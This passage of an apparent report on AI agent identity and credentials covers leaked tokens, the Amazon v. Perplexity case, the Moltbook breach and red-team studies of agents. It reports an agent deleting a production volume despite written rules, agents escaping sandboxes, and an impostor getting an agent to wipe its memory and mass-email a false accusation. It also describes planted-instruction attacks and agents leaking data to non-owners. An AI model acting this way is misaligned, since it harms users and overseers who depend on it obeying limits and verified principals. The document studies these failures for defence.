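A sandbox around the agent also doesn't restrict other software on the computer. An infostealer running under the developer's account can read the configuration files directly.

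Many tools ask the user before the agent does something risky. This can help when the user reads the question, but Microsoft's security testers have seen approval prompts ignored, or bypassed through a policy planted in the agent's memory. PocketOS relied partly on written rules against destructive commands, but the agent read them and still deleted the volume. Crane reasonably concludes that limits have to be in the token system and the API, where a model cannot disregard them.

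Agents occasionally break out of sandboxes. Akamai describes one that escaped in July 2026, during a test with its safety filters switched off, and then broke into another organisation's production systems. The agent that got into WorkOS's internal tool had also escaped from a test environment. For most companies, though, a more likely failure is leaving a key inside the sandbox.

### Secret scanning

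A secret scanner searches code and other files for strings that look like credentials. Some scanners also check with the issuing service whether a key still works. The best time to scan is before a developer publishes the code, because nobody outside has seen the key yet.

Once a key is published, the company has to find and cancel it before an attacker uses it. Suppose the company scans its public code once a day, while an attacker's agent finds each new key one hour after it appears. If developers publish at random times, the company finds a key first only when the daily scan runs within that hour, which is 1 time in 24, or about 4%. With a scan every ten minutes, it would always find the key first, but engineers may hesitate to cancel a key that several agents share.

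Help Net Security's *AI agents now hunt leaked GitHub secrets* (2026), an article sponsored by GitGuardian, argues for replacing exposed keys automatically. GitGuardian has a commercial interest in the subject, but the argument is sound when attackers need only hours. The hard part is installing the new key everywhere the old one was used, which requires a company to know where that was.

Scanners are good at recognising keys with a fixed format but worse at spotting ordinary passwords in text. Microsoft has built an AI-based scanner that looks for credentials in unstructured text and tries to identify what each one gives access to. A tool like this could help find keys in support messages, where the Drift thieves found them.

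A scan of public code could not have found the PocketOS token, because it was in a local file. A scan of the laptop might have found it, but Crane knew the company had stored a token for managing domains and saw no danger in it. Crane says PocketOS would never have stored the token if it had known the token could be used to delete production data. A warning would have helped only if it had included how much access the token gave.

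PocketOS would then have needed somewhere else to put it. Okta recommends using short-lived access tokens and keeping the refresh token in a password manager or the system's keychain, which encrypts secrets. This is much safer than a text file if someone copies the disk. But an agent working under the developer's account may be able to use the token without reading it, by running a command-line tool that is allowed to fetch it from the keychain. Some companies therefore use a broker that holds the key and decides which of the agent's requests to pass on to the service.

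## People who lend an agent their own login, and Amazon v. Perplexity

An agent can do a lot without its own credentials. Someone who has logged in to an online shop can ask an agent in the same browser to buy something, and the agent works inside the open session. The shop receives requests from the customer's account and can't easily tell that software is making them. Amazon sued the AI search company Perplexity over this arrangement in November 2025. The law firm Jones Day, in *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026), calls the case a first major judicial test for AI agents.

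### Inside a session that is already open

Suppose Maria logs in to an online shop with her password and a second factor, and her browser receives a session cookie. She then asks the browser's agent to reorder printer paper.

Perplexity's browser, Comet, runs on the user's own computer much as Chrome does. According to Judge Milan Smith (2026) in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*, the browser's agent, the Assistant, takes screenshots of the page and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site. If the instruction is to click "Add to basket", the browser sends the shop the same request that Maria's own click would have produced, with her cookie and from her computer and network address.

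Each request also carries a user-agent string, a short text that identifies the browser. Perplexity could have used this string to indicate when the Assistant was active, and Smith puts its decision not to do so at the core of the dispute. An agent can identify itself this way, but because any program can copy the string, a site can't rely on it to detect agents that pose as ordinary browsers.

The identity security company Token had the same problem with an agent it built for its own product. In The Hacker News' *We Built An Agent That Broke All of Our Security Rules* (2026), Token explains that its server could not tell the agent's clicks from the user's, because nothing in a session cookie shows who is using it.

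Many agents can log in with passwords that the user has saved with them. The Hacker News' *Bring Your Own Agent* (2026) points out that such a login to a company's application looks like an employee's. Meta's personal agent, Muse, securely stores whatever its user shares with it, and Meta says the agent can use a stored password without seeing it. That may keep the password away from the language model, but the website still receives what looks like an ordinary login by the customer.

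### What the website can no longer do

The shop can't give the agent less access than Maria has. It could ask for the password again before any change of address, but it would have to ask people as well.

Token could restrict its own agent because it wrote both the agent and the application. The agent can't fill in secret fields, and it needs the user's approval to save anything. Browser makers also set limits: Chrome's agent needs a person's approval before it makes a payment or sends mass emails, and Microsoft lets administrators limit agents to certain sites. But Token found that neither Google nor Microsoft describes a way for the browser to signal to a website that its agent is in control. A shop can't rely on the browser makers' limits because it doesn't know when they apply.

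A hijacked agent is also hard to spot. If a product review contains planted instructions to send a gift card to a stranger and the agent follows them, the order arrives from Maria's computer with Maria's cookie. A fraud system may flag the purchase as unusual, but the device and login are genuine. Tying the session to her device would not help, since the agent runs on that device. If the shop becomes suspicious, it has to end Maria's session or lock her account, because it cannot cut off the agent alone.

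There is little evidence that this threatens Amazon in particular. Amazon told the court that several security researchers had confirmed risks in Comet. Perplexity replied that Amazon's own expert could not fully reproduce them and that it had dealt with any such risks. Smith noted that only one of the expert's examples involved a shopping website, and it was not Amazon.

A shared login also makes it hard to tell who placed an order. Suppose Maria disputes a charge for twelve printers. She may have ordered them and changed her mind, the agent may have misread her request, or it may have followed text someone else planted. The shop's log would be the same in each case. The agent's vendor could probably tell which happened if it kept the screenshots and instructions, but the shop doesn't have those. Chrome labels its agent's page visits in the user's browsing history, so one of the parties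 to the dispute holds that record.

### Guessing which visitors are agents

Websites can look for signs of automation, such as unusually fast or regular clicks. Amazon at first identified and blocked the Assistant, and its employees spent many hours building tools to detect it. But this kind of detection also flags people by mistake. Suppose a shop has a million visits a day, 2% of them by agents. Its detector catches 90% of the agents and wrongly flags 1% of the people. It flags 18,000 agents and 9,800 people, so about 35% of the visitors it blocks are customers doing their own shopping.

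Agents could spare websites this work by identifying themselves, but most do not appear to. *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Leon Staufer and colleagues' catalogue of 30 prominent agents, found that most did not tell users or anyone else by default that they were AI. At least six used browser labels or network addresses that made their traffic resemble a person's. The index relies largely on what developers publish, so it may miss agents that identify themselves but whose documentation does not mention it.

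### Two views of a customer's permission

SiliconANGLE (2025) reports that, about a year before the lawsuit, Amazon asked Perplexity to stop using shopping agents, and that Perplexity agreed but started again with Comet. Amazon filed its complaint on 4 November 2025, according to Law360's *Amazon.com Services LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (2025). It accused Perplexity of computer fraud under the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) and a similar California law.

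Amazon argues, first, that a customer may use an account but cannot authorise another company to enter Amazon's systems after Amazon has told that company to stay out. Its second argument, reported in Engadget's *Perplexity has successfully overturned Amazon's injunction on its AI shopping bot*, is that Perplexity disguised the Assistant as an ordinary Chrome browser. The companies still dispute whether Perplexity knowingly changed the Assistant's user-agent string after Amazon first blocked it.

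Perplexity replied the same day in a post titled *Bullying Is Not Innovation*, arguing that an assistant belongs to its user, should have the user's permissions, and should be indistinguishable from the user to the websites it visits. In court, Perplexity compared the Assistant to Apple's Safari browser, which can fill in a customer's address and card number at checkout without anyone thinking that Apple has accessed Amazon's computers. On this view, any intention behind a purchase is the customer's.

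Amazon answered that Safari only displays pages and fills in forms, while the Assistant chooses its own steps on instructions from Perplexity's servers. This difference matters because Maria may never see the product page on which the agent makes its choice, which makes it hard to treat every click as hers. But she did ask for the paper, and she would presumably consider herself the buyer, not Perplexity.

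Both companies have a commercial interest in the dispute. Perplexity wants people to use its browser. Amazon has its own shopping assistants and sells advertising that an agent can skip, which SiliconANGLE suggests could cost Amazon tens of billions of dollars. Digital Watch's *Perplexity's Comet hits Amazon's policy wall* reports that critics fear disclosure rules could be used to keep competitors out. Amazon is not a neutral judge of which agents are safe, because it has rival products, though none of this shows that its security concerns are insincere.

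### The March injunction

In March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney of the federal district court in San Francisco granted Amazon a preliminary injunction against Perplexity, a temporary order that lasts until the court decides the case. At the hearing, she had described the decision as a close call. She found strong evidence that Perplexity entered password-protected accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon", as quoted in Engadget's *Amazon wins a temporary injunction against Perplexity's Comet browser*.

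That distinction came from *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, a 2016 decision by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States. Power Ventures ran a site that gathered people's contacts from several social networks. With its users' consent, it had messages sent to their Facebook friends, and it continued after Facebook told it in writing to stop. The court held it liable under the CFAA, so a website could bar a company from access even if the site's users had agreed to it.

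Chesney's order barred Perplexity from using AI agents in the protected parts of Amazon's systems. It also required Perplexity to destroy the data it had obtained there and certify that it had done so, according to eWeek's *Amazon Wins Injunction Against Perplexity Over Comet Browser Access*. Chesney delayed the order for seven days so that Perplexity could appeal. The Ninth Circuit then put it on hold, as Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reported on 17 March, so the ban never took effect.

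### What the appeals court decided

At the hearing in June, Judge Eric Tung suggested that "the user is giving the key to Perplexity", which then enters Amazon's computers. He added that much of the case depended on which analogy was proper, Stockopedia reports.

On 4 August the three judges, including Tung, cancelled the injunction and sent the case back to Chesney. Under the CFAA, Amazon has to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation. The judges considered only the question of access. Perplexity's servers exchange screenshots and instructions with the customer's computer, but on the evidence before the court they never contact Amazon's servers directly. Smith concluded that the customer accesses Amazon, using the Assistant as a tool.

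The court in *Power Ventures* had assumed that the company accessed Facebook and focused on authorisation, so the case did not settle the point. Smith also relied on the rule of lenity, under which courts read an ambiguous criminal law in the defendant's favour. The CFAA is mainly a criminal law, and Amazon's reading might have made customers criminally liable for helping Perplexity gain access.

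The decision is easy to overstate, because it concerns a temporary order and one word in each of two statutes.

| Question | Position after the August ruling |
|---|---|
| Did Perplexity "access" Amazon's computers under the CFAA or the California law? | Probably not, on the evidence so far |
| Would the answer change if Perplexity controlled the agent more directly? | Left open |
| Does a customer's permission override Amazon's refusal? | Not reached |
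| Must an agent identify itself to a website? | Not decided |
| Could Perplexity be liable on other grounds, such as tort? | Left open |
| May Amazon restrict agents through its terms for customers? | The ruling does not prevent it |

The third row matters most for the dispute about permission. Perplexity won without establishing that an agent has its user's rights. The court accepted that the user was the one acting, so it didn't have to decide what happens when a company itself enters a website with only the user's consent.

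The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that supported Perplexity's position in court, welcomed the ruling, saying it was technically correct because users operate the tool. The Software & Information Industry Association sided with Amazon. It complained of "profound uncertainty" about when an agent's operator is responsible for what the agent does, according to MLex's *Software group backs rehearing in Amazon case against Perplexity AI* (2026).

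That complaint has some force. If the law treats every action as the customer's, Amazon may be able to sue the customer. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, calls the new precedent better than the one it replaced. But Eric Goldman, an internet law professor who added comments to the post, asks where the decision leaves Perplexity's users. He also expects courts to look more closely at what each vendor does to help its agent, though nobody yet knows where they will draw the line. A vendor that runs the browser on its own servers might well fall on the other side of that line from Perplexity.

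### From computer crime to contract

Amazon asked the Ninth Circuit to reconsider its ruling. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court left it in place on 10 September.

Eleven days later, Amazon filed an amended complaint that relies on contract law instead of hacking law. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the complaint accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted. Perplexity's victory depended on how its servers, the customer's computer and Amazon's servers communicate. If Amazon can prove that the court misunderstood this, the question of access could reopen.

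Amazon had begun blocking Muse the evening before, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the stores where the agent can shop. Customers who sent Muse to Amazon saw a notice that an unauthorised AI agent was violating the Conditions of Use they had agreed to. Amazon says that Muse does not identify itself while browsing and appears to capture and store customers' credentials. Meta had already said in its launch announcement that Muse cannot see passwords.

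Websites normally use a file called robots.txt to tell automated visitors, by name, which pages to avoid. *Amazon Blocked Meta's Muse, And Robots.txt Had Nothing To Say* (Manic, 2026) explains that this did not work against Muse because the agent gave no name to list in the file. Terms of use avoid this problem because they bind the customer, whose name Amazon knows. But they also put the risk on the person least likely to have read them. Goldman worries that people could accidentally incur serious legal liability if more websites put up barriers of this kind.

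### Disclosure and the power to refuse

The two companies' main claims are compatible in principle. An agent could have all of Maria's rights and still identify itself as an agent. This would be delegation, with both names in the record, whereas Comet's failure to identify itself amounts to impersonation. If the agent identified itself, the shop could log its actions separately and ask for confirmation of large orders.

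Perplexity has a good reason not to identify the Assistant. Amazon had told Perplexity to keep out, and a truthful user-agent string would have let Amazon block the Assistant at once. Amazon's spokesperson, Lara Hendrickson, said during the Muse dispute that agents should operate openly and respect a business's decision about whether to take part. Perplexity objects to the second requirement. Signed requests would identify an agent more reliably than a user-agent string does, but Amazon could use them to block the agent just as easily.

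Hendrickson compared shopping agents to food delivery apps, which deal openly with the restaurants they order from. The comparison fits Amazon's argument about disclosure, but it applies less well to an agent that buys one packet of paper through the customer's own account, because a delivery app is a business with its own account and customers.

### When budgeting apps held bank passwords

Banks have had a very similar dispute for much longer. From the late 2000s, budgeting services such as Mint asked people for their online banking passwords. Their software then logged in as the customer and copied balances and transactions from the page, a practice known as screen scraping. The app only needed to read transactions, but the password gave it access to the whole account. To the bank, the software's logins looked like a customer logging in unusually often.

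In late 2015, several large American banks cut off or slowed access for some of the companies that collected this data, and customers' apps stopped updating. The following spring, Jamie Dimon, the head of JPMorgan Chase, complained to shareholders that these companies took far more information than they needed and often kept taking it for years after customers lost interest in the app.

The app makers also had reason to change, because a scraper can fail whenever a bank redesigns its website or adds a second factor. In January 2017, JPMorgan and Intuit, which then owned Mint, agreed on a system of limited tokens. Customers would log in at the bank's site and choose which accounts to share, so Intuit would no longer need their passwords. The bank could see which company was requesting data, and a customer could cut off one app's access without changing a password.

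Other large banks made similar agreements. By 2025, the Financial Data Exchange, an industry body that sets a common standard for this access, counted more than 100 million connected accounts. But screen scraping continued, especially at smaller banks that had not built a replacement.

The argument about control continued even with tokens. When PNC tightened its security in 2019, some customers could no longer connect their accounts to the payment app Venmo. PNC suggested that they try Zelle, a competing service it co-owns with other banks. In 2024, the US consumer finance regulator issued a rule that would have made banks share customers' data without charge. Banking groups sued immediately, and in 2025 the regulator began reconsidering the rule. JPMorgan meanwhile announced fees for access to its customers' data, and by September 2025 the data company Plaid had agreed to pay.

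The European Union divided control over access differently. Under rules that have applied in full since September 2019, a licensed app must identify itself to the bank with a certificate instead of posing as the customer. If the customer consents, the bank must give the app access and can refuse only for specific reasons, such as evidence of fraud.

### What carries over to agents

People stopped sharing their bank passwords, to the extent that they did, when banks offered another way to connect that took no more effort and broke less often. Blocking alone had not stopped them. NIST likewise says that for consumers' agents, the "secure path" must also be the "easy path", or people will keep sharing credentials.

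That is a demanding standard for shopping, because letting an agent use an open session takes no effort. A shop could ask Maria once, on its own page, to approve an agent that may spend up to $50 an order and deliver only to her saved address. She might accept that, particularly if the agent worked more reliably, but she is unlikely to go through a registration process at every shop she uses.

The limits are also harder to write than they were for budgeting apps. Permission to read transactions covers nearly everything a budgeting app does, but an agent might compare prices, place an order, argue about a refund and cancel a subscription in one afternoon. An agent may also visit websites its vendor has never dealt with. A few thousand banks could negotiate agreements with a handful of data companies, but the owners of millions of websites can't negotiate with every agent maker.

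Shops also have less reason than banks to cooperate. A bank keeps its customer's deposits whichever budgeting app the customer uses, while a shop that admits an outside agent may lose advertising revenue and some of its influence over what people buy. The Ninth Circuit has not given American customers a right to use an agent at a shop that doesn't want it. Without such a right, or a commercial agreement with the same effect, an agent that identifies itself risks being blocked, so its maker has a reason to keep it looking like the customer.

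## Agents that cannot prove who they are to each other

When an agent shops with Maria's login, the shop at least knows whose account the agent is using. An agent that receives a message from another agent may have only the name on the message to identify the sender. *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, explains that messages between agents typically carry no cryptographic authentication. Agents often infer who is writing from the conversation and a description of the sender's role, and an attacker can imitate both.

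*Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* (2026) describes programs that pass a task along a chain of agents and identify each agent by its place in the chain rather than by name. The program accepts whatever answers from that place as the right agent. If a call fails and the program retries, an attacker's software can supply the second answer, because the program doesn't check that it has reached the same agent as before.

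Suppose Maria's assistant orders from a supplier's agent every month, then receives a message in that agent's name with new bank details. The assistant needs to check whether the sender is the agent it dealt with last month. It may also need to check whether the sender is an agent at all, since a person could be typing under the agent's name. A signature is good evidence that the sender is the same as before, but very poor evidence of whether the sender is an agent or a person. Moltbook, a social network for agents, launched without a reliable way to establish either.

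### How an agent joined Moltbook

Moltbook opened on 28 January 2026 as a discussion site similar to Reddit, where agents would post and people would only read. By 31 January it was receiving nearly 43,000 posts a day, according to *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026). The site's founder said publicly that AI had written all its code.

Moltbook's founder built the site for OpenClaw, a free program that connects a language model to its owner's files, mail and chat apps. Software developer Simon Willison wrote at the time that an owner signed up an agent by sending it a link to a page of instructions, which the agent followed to register through Moltbook's API. Okta's *Agents run amok* explains that Moltbook then generated an API key that let the agent post.

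To claim an agent, its owner had to post about it on the social network X. *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents* (2026) used X accounts to match 10,659 agents with their owners. The claim showed that someone with that X account had once vouched for the agent. It did not authenticate later posts, and anyone with the key could post under the agent's name.

### The open database

On 31 January, researchers at the security company Wiz looked through the code that Moltbook sent to every visitor's browser and found a key to its database within minutes. The database provider, Supabase, designs such keys to be public but relies on customers to set rules about which records a visitor may see. Moltbook had not set these rules, so anyone with the key could read and change the whole database.

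Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* reports the exposure of about 1.5 million agent tokens, 35,000 email addresses and 4,060 private conversations between agents. Some of the conversations contained plaintext keys for other services, including OpenAI. An agent could therefore expose its owner's OpenAI key by including it in a private message on an unrelated site.

Moltbook identified an agent only by its token, and anyone who had the token could control the agent's account, including its name, followers and reputation score. One record that Wiz published belonged to an agent called KingMolt, which had a reputation score of 502,223. The record also held the codes for registering the agent and claiming ownership of it. A thief with KingMolt's token could have posted to its followers under its name and reputation, and KingMolt could not have proved that someone else wrote the posts.

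Wiz could also edit agents' posts without their tokens, and did so once as a test after Moltbook's first fixes. An attacker could have planted instructions in an old post by a well-known agent, where thousands of other agents might read them.

Moltbook closed the last gap a little over three hours after Wiz first made contact. Wiz does not report that anyone misused the database, but another researcher, Jameson O'Reilly, had found the same fault independently, so it was not hard to find. The site then went offline for about 44 hours and cancelled every token, and owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. The old tokens could not show who rightfully owned an agent, because a stolen copy would have been identical to the original. Moltbook would have needed other evidence, such as the owner's X account, to settle a dispute.

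### A person with a script

Even if nobody had stolen a token, readers could not have known that an agent had written a post. Wiz found that the site had no way to check whether an "agent" was AI, so a person could register an account, take the key and send posts with a simple script.

The 1.5 million registered agents belonged to only about 17,000 people, or 88 agents per owner, and there was no limit on how many one person could register. Few of these agents were active. *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents* counted only 20,894 that had posted by 2 February, about 1.4% of the total, and notes that many owners signed up but never set up their agents. But one unused agent per owner would explain only a small fraction of the accounts that had not posted, so people presumably registered most of them in bulk.

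Li tried to distinguish agents from people by the timing of their posts. OpenClaw wakes an agent at regular intervals, typically every four hours or more, to read the site and decide whether to post, but a person can tell an agent to post at any time. For each account, Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between posts by the average gap. Gaps of 4, 5, 4 and 3 hours score about 0.2, while gaps of 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours have the same average but score about 1.3.

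Li treats a score below 0.5 as a sign that an agent is working by itself, and a score above 1 as a sign of human influence. Among the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3% scored below 0.5 and 54.8% scored above 1. The shutdown gave Li's reading some support. Accounts with irregular rhythms made up 87.7% of those that posted in the first six hours after the site reopened, as one would expect if people ran them and noticed the outage.

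The method can't establish whether any particular author is a person or an agent, though. A script that a person runs on a timer looks like an agent, and an agent may look like a person if it runs on a laptop that its owner closes at night. Li also found no link between an account's posting rhythm and simple signs of human involvement in its posts, such as promotional language.

Moltbook added a test to keep people from posting. This is harder than keeping programs out, as an ordinary CAPTCHA tries to do, because a person can use any program they like. In an experiment on the site, *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) gave agents instructions for passing the test. Agents had to solve an arithmetic problem hidden in garbled text within five minutes, and ten failures would get an account suspended. *When Agents Talk* (10a Labs, 2026) points out that people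 could pass the test by hand or with a language model. 10a Labs also found two spam campaigns that at their peak produced about 5,000 posts in a single minute.

Meta agreed to buy Moltbook on 10 March, as Bloomberg's *Meta to Acquire Moltbook, Viral Social Network for AI Agents* (2026) reported. In an internal message quoted in Tech Newsday's *Meta acquires AI agent network Moltbook*, the Meta executive Vishal Shah praised Moltbook's registry, "where agents are verified and tethered to human owners". A link to an owner gives others someone to hold responsible, but it doesn't show whether the owner or the agent wrote a given post.

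### Six agents and twenty researchers

Nobody has shown that an impostor did any damage through Moltbook's stolen tokens. The best detailed account of what an impostor can do to an agent comes from a laboratory experiment from the same weeks. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) ran six OpenClaw agents and invited 20 AI researchers to try to break them over two weeks. Four of the agents used Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6.

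Each agent ran day and night on its own virtual machine, with an email account, file storage and the ability to run commands. It could also edit the files that held its memory and instructions. People and agents talked mainly through Discord, a chat service. Each agent's instructions identified the owner who controlled it, but the model had no dependable way to verify that a message came from that person.

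One agent, Ash, belonged to a researcher called Chris. Another researcher repeatedly asked Ash for sensitive information about other users. Ash refused and said such requests should go to Chris. The researcher then changed their display name to "Chris", which any Discord user can do, and tried again in the same channel. Ash noticed that the account's user ID, a number that doesn't change with the display name, was not Chris's, and refused again.

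The researcher kept the false name and opened a new private channel with Ash. This time Ash accepted the impostor as its owner and, when told to shut down, began preparing to do so. On the impostor's instructions, it deleted the files that held its memory, tool settings, character and records of the people it had dealt with. The impostor also changed Ash's name and reassigned administrative access.

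Ash gave opposite answers because it had different information in the two channels. In the original channel, it could see the earlier suspicious requests and compare the user IDs. The private channel had no history, so Ash judged the sender by their name and the tone of their messages. Ash may therefore have refused the first time more because it recognised the person who had just been asking for secrets than because it knew Chris.

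Shapira and colleagues suggest writing the owner's user ID into the agent's permanent instructions so that the agent could check it in every channel. That would be an easy and useful fix on Discord, but an agent that also takes instructions by email would need a separate identifier for email.

After the two weeks, a researcher used the same trick to make Ash spread a false accusation. Posing as Chris, she told Ash that a man with an invented name was threatening to harm Chris and other Jews, and asked it to warn everyone it could. Ash emailed the warning to its entire contact list. It also tried to post the warning on Moltbook, but its account there was suspended. Within minutes, people in the study were asking about the message.

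### Attempts that failed

Several researchers had tried to pose as an owner before one succeeded. The agents also resisted other kinds of deception. One researcher hid malicious instructions in encoded text and in an image to make an agent spread them to others, then tried to get past the agent's limits with fake administrator commands. The agent decoded the hidden text, recognised the instructions as an attack and refused more than a dozen variations. An agent refused to forge the sender's address on an email, even when the researcher presented it as a harmless technical challenge.

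Another researcher emailed two agents, Doug and Mira, claiming to be their owner, Andy. The researcher wrote that an impostor had taken over Andy's Discord and email accounts and that the agents should stop obeying the impostor. Both refused, but they checked the story by messaging Andy's Discord account and received the reply, "I am still me, your creator". An impostor who controlled that account could have sent the same reply. The agents then congratulated each other on catching the attack, although both had relied on the same evidence. They also rejected the other proofs of identity they were offered, so a real owner who had lost his accounts could not have regained control this way.

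Doug and Mira did better when one had information that the other lacked. A researcher had asked each of them separately to move a file. Doug refused and Mira agreed. When they later discussed the requests on Discord, Doug warned Mira that they followed the same suspicious pattern, and Mira said it would stop complying with them. This defence is promising, but it depends on the warning being genuine, and Ash's false alarm relied on the same willingness to share warnings.

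Researchers often did not need to impersonate anyone. Doug and Mira carried out most requests from people who were openly not their owner, as long as the requests didn't look harmful. Ash gave one such person a list of 124 emails, most of them unrelated to that person. Better proof of identity would not have helped here unless the agents had also used it to decide whose instructions to follow.

Shapira and colleagues set out only to show that these failures can happen. They did not record every unsuccessful attempt, so nobody can calculate a success rate from their cases. The agents ran on early, unreliable software that the team upgraded partway through, and people started most of the agents' actions. In the display name case, a person impersonated another person to an agent, so the case is only indirect evidence of how an agent would treat another agent posing as someone else.

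### Larger tests since then

Ash's mistake also appears in ordinary code. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026) examines 470 security advisories filed against OpenClaw between January and April 2026. About a quarter (119) concerned connections to chat services, and the recurring cause was that the code trusted details about the sender that the sender could change. An impostor could exploit such a fault without persuading the model of anything.

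*ClawSafety* (2026) tested how much a familiar name matters to an agent. Each of eight cases used an email to try to extract five planted secrets. The agent revealed all 40 secrets when its workspace named its colleagues, but only 19 when job titles replaced the names, although the malicious text was the same. Eight cases is a small sample. The paper attributes the drop to the agent no longer being able to verify that the sender was a known colleague, but matching a name is weak verification, as Ash's case shows.

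A more controlled test gave agents reliable information about who had written what. Siu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *SudoBench*, first examined four agent programs from the OpenClaw family. They found that none passed the model a stable identifier for the sender, and one showed it only a chat number and a first name. (Ash evidently could see Discord user IDs, so this must vary with the version or the chat service.)

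The researchers then built 135 pairs of tasks. In one type, a user asks the agent to read a memo and do what it says. The memo's text is the same in both tasks, but a verified colleague wrote one and an unverified outsider wrote the other. The agent passes only if it acts on the colleague's memo and refuses the outsider's. Without labels showing the difference, ten leading models passed 5.8% of all the pairs, and those passes were just chance variation. With verified labels and a list of what the user was allowed to do, the models passed 49%.

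Even with that big improvement, the models were still wrong on about half the pairs. In many of the remaining errors, the model refused a legitimate request, often because it thought the data was too sensitive. Even if software had blocked every unauthorised action, the models would have passed only 63% of the pairs. Siu and colleagues excluded attacks on the identity check itself, so their results show how well agents act when the sender has been correctly identified, not how well they identify the sender.

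*Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing impersonation between agents. In its 1,890 tasks, a coordinating agent divides work among four others, one of which gives dangerous advice. The researchers changed the labels that showed which company's model each agent used, without always changing the agents. When the labels were true, the coordinator obtained the dangerous advice in 25.9% of tasks. After they swapped the labels for the coordinator's own model family and for outside models, this rose to 74.6%. The share of tasks in which the dangerous advice determined what the system did rose from 18.1% to 25.3%.

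The study also tested hiding the labels and, separately, proving that they were genuine. These tests used a single model, Minimax-M3, as coordinator in three agent programs. The table shows harm scores at the end of the task, where higher is worse.

| Agent program | Ordinary labels | Hidden labels | Proven labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode | 17.6 | 18.1 | 24.1 |
| OpenClaw | 16.7 | 14.4 | 16.9 |
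| Pi | 20.6 | 22.1 | 23.4 |

Proven labels were associated with more harm in all three programs, though the difference in OpenClaw was negligible. Mao and colleagues think that proof made the label more persuasive without making the agent behind it any safer. They recommend hiding labels as the most consistent defence because it improved most of their other measures, though it reduced final harm only in OpenClaw. The results come from one coordinating model and may not hold generally, but they raise an important concern that an agent may treat proof of who is speaking as proof that the speaker is right.

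### What signatures would have changed

If each agent on Moltbook had created its own private key and registered only the matching public key, anyone who read the database would have found 1.5 million public keys, which cannot be used to sign messages. Moltbook could have got some of this protection more simply by storing a hash of each token, a scrambled version that lets a site check the token without keeping a usable copy. But tokens could still have leaked from the agents or from logs of their requests.

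Signatures would also have exposed edits to old posts, provided that readers had the author's public key from a source other than the site's database. An intruder who can change the database can replace the public key stored there, then sign the altered post with their own key. ClawKit's *moltbook-signed-posts*, an add-on for signing posts, works without the site's support, but it protects only readers who check the signatures.

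Ash would have been much safer if Chris had cryptographically signed his instructions. The impostor's display name would then have made no difference in either channel, and the same signature check would have worked for email. But software outside the agent's control would have to store Chris's public key and check the signatures, because Ash could edit its own instructions. In another test, a researcher persuaded Ash to store a link to a "constitution" that the researcher later rewrote. An attacker who can influence the agent's stored instructions in this way may also be able to replace the owner's key.

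Andy could have used a signature to answer the claim that someone had stolen his accounts. If he had kept his private key on a separate device, a thief in his Discord account could not have signed for him, and Doug and Mira would not have had to ask the suspect account whether it had been stolen. A real owner locked out of Discord could have proved his identity the same way.

None of this works once someone has stolen the private key, which *A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants* (2026) lists among the credentials an intruder could collect from an agent's machine. Other agents might even trust the thief's signed messages more than they would have trusted unsigned ones. They need a way to learn that the owner has cancelled the key, and the owner needs another way to prove their identity when replacing it.

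A signed message can also be false. Ash itself sent the false accusation to its contacts, so its signature would have been valid. It would have helped more if the recipients had expected a signed instruction from Chris as well, because the impostor could not have produced one. But if Chris himself had been mistaken, the accusation would have been false even with two genuine signatures.

One person can also make as many keys as they like. Moltbook's 17,000 owners could have created 1.5 million keys in an afternoon and signed every post correctly. A reader who saw a thousand signed posts in agreement would not know whether they came from a thousand owners or one. A limit of five agents per owner would have capped the site at 85,000 agents, less than 6% of the number registered, but only if people could not get round it by opening more X accounts.

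Signatures also would not have shown which posts came from agents, because a person's script can sign posts as well as an agent can. Hardware can sometimes provide evidence of what software a machine is running, which would be better than a signature alone, but an owner can still dictate what the agent posts. Signed agent descriptions can state what an agent is and who runs it, but the reader has to trust whoever signed them.

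A program that its owner can copy can have trouble telling its own past messages from those of a copy. In an experiment by Shapira and colleagues, an agent called Flux read its own earlier Discord messages and concluded that a second Flux had written them. It began posting its source code publicly to compare itself with the supposed second Flux, and took about six minutes to sort out the confusion. Signatures on the messages would not have ruled out a second Flux, because a real copy would probably have had the same key. Flux would have needed a separate key for each running copy, or a reliable record of what it had already sent.

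## Giving each agent its own key inside one company

A signature is useful only to someone who knows which public key to trust. Two agents that meet on an open network may have no reliable way to find out which key that is. This is easier inside one company, because the same staff can run the agents, the identity provider and many of the services. South judges that OAuth already works well there, at least while the user is waiting for the agent to finish.

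Suppose Maria's company now hosts the customer database itself and wants to replace the API key that its ten agents share. Each agent needs its own private key. If engineers leave a password in a file so that an agent can log in and collect its key, they have only replaced one secret in a file with another.

### How an agent gets its first credential

SPIFFE, the standard for giving identities to running programs, avoids the starting password. The platform checks where and how a program is running, which is called attestation, and issues a credential if the answers are right. SPIFFE's *SPIRE Concepts* explains how SPIRE, software that implements the standard, does this on Amazon's cloud. A central server signs identities, and a small helper program runs on each machine. (SPIRE calls the helper an "agent", but it has nothing to do with AI.)

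An administrator first registers the office assistant with the server. The entry contains the assistant's identifier and the properties a program must have to receive that identifier, such as the operating system account it runs under, the location of its program file and the group of machines it belongs to.

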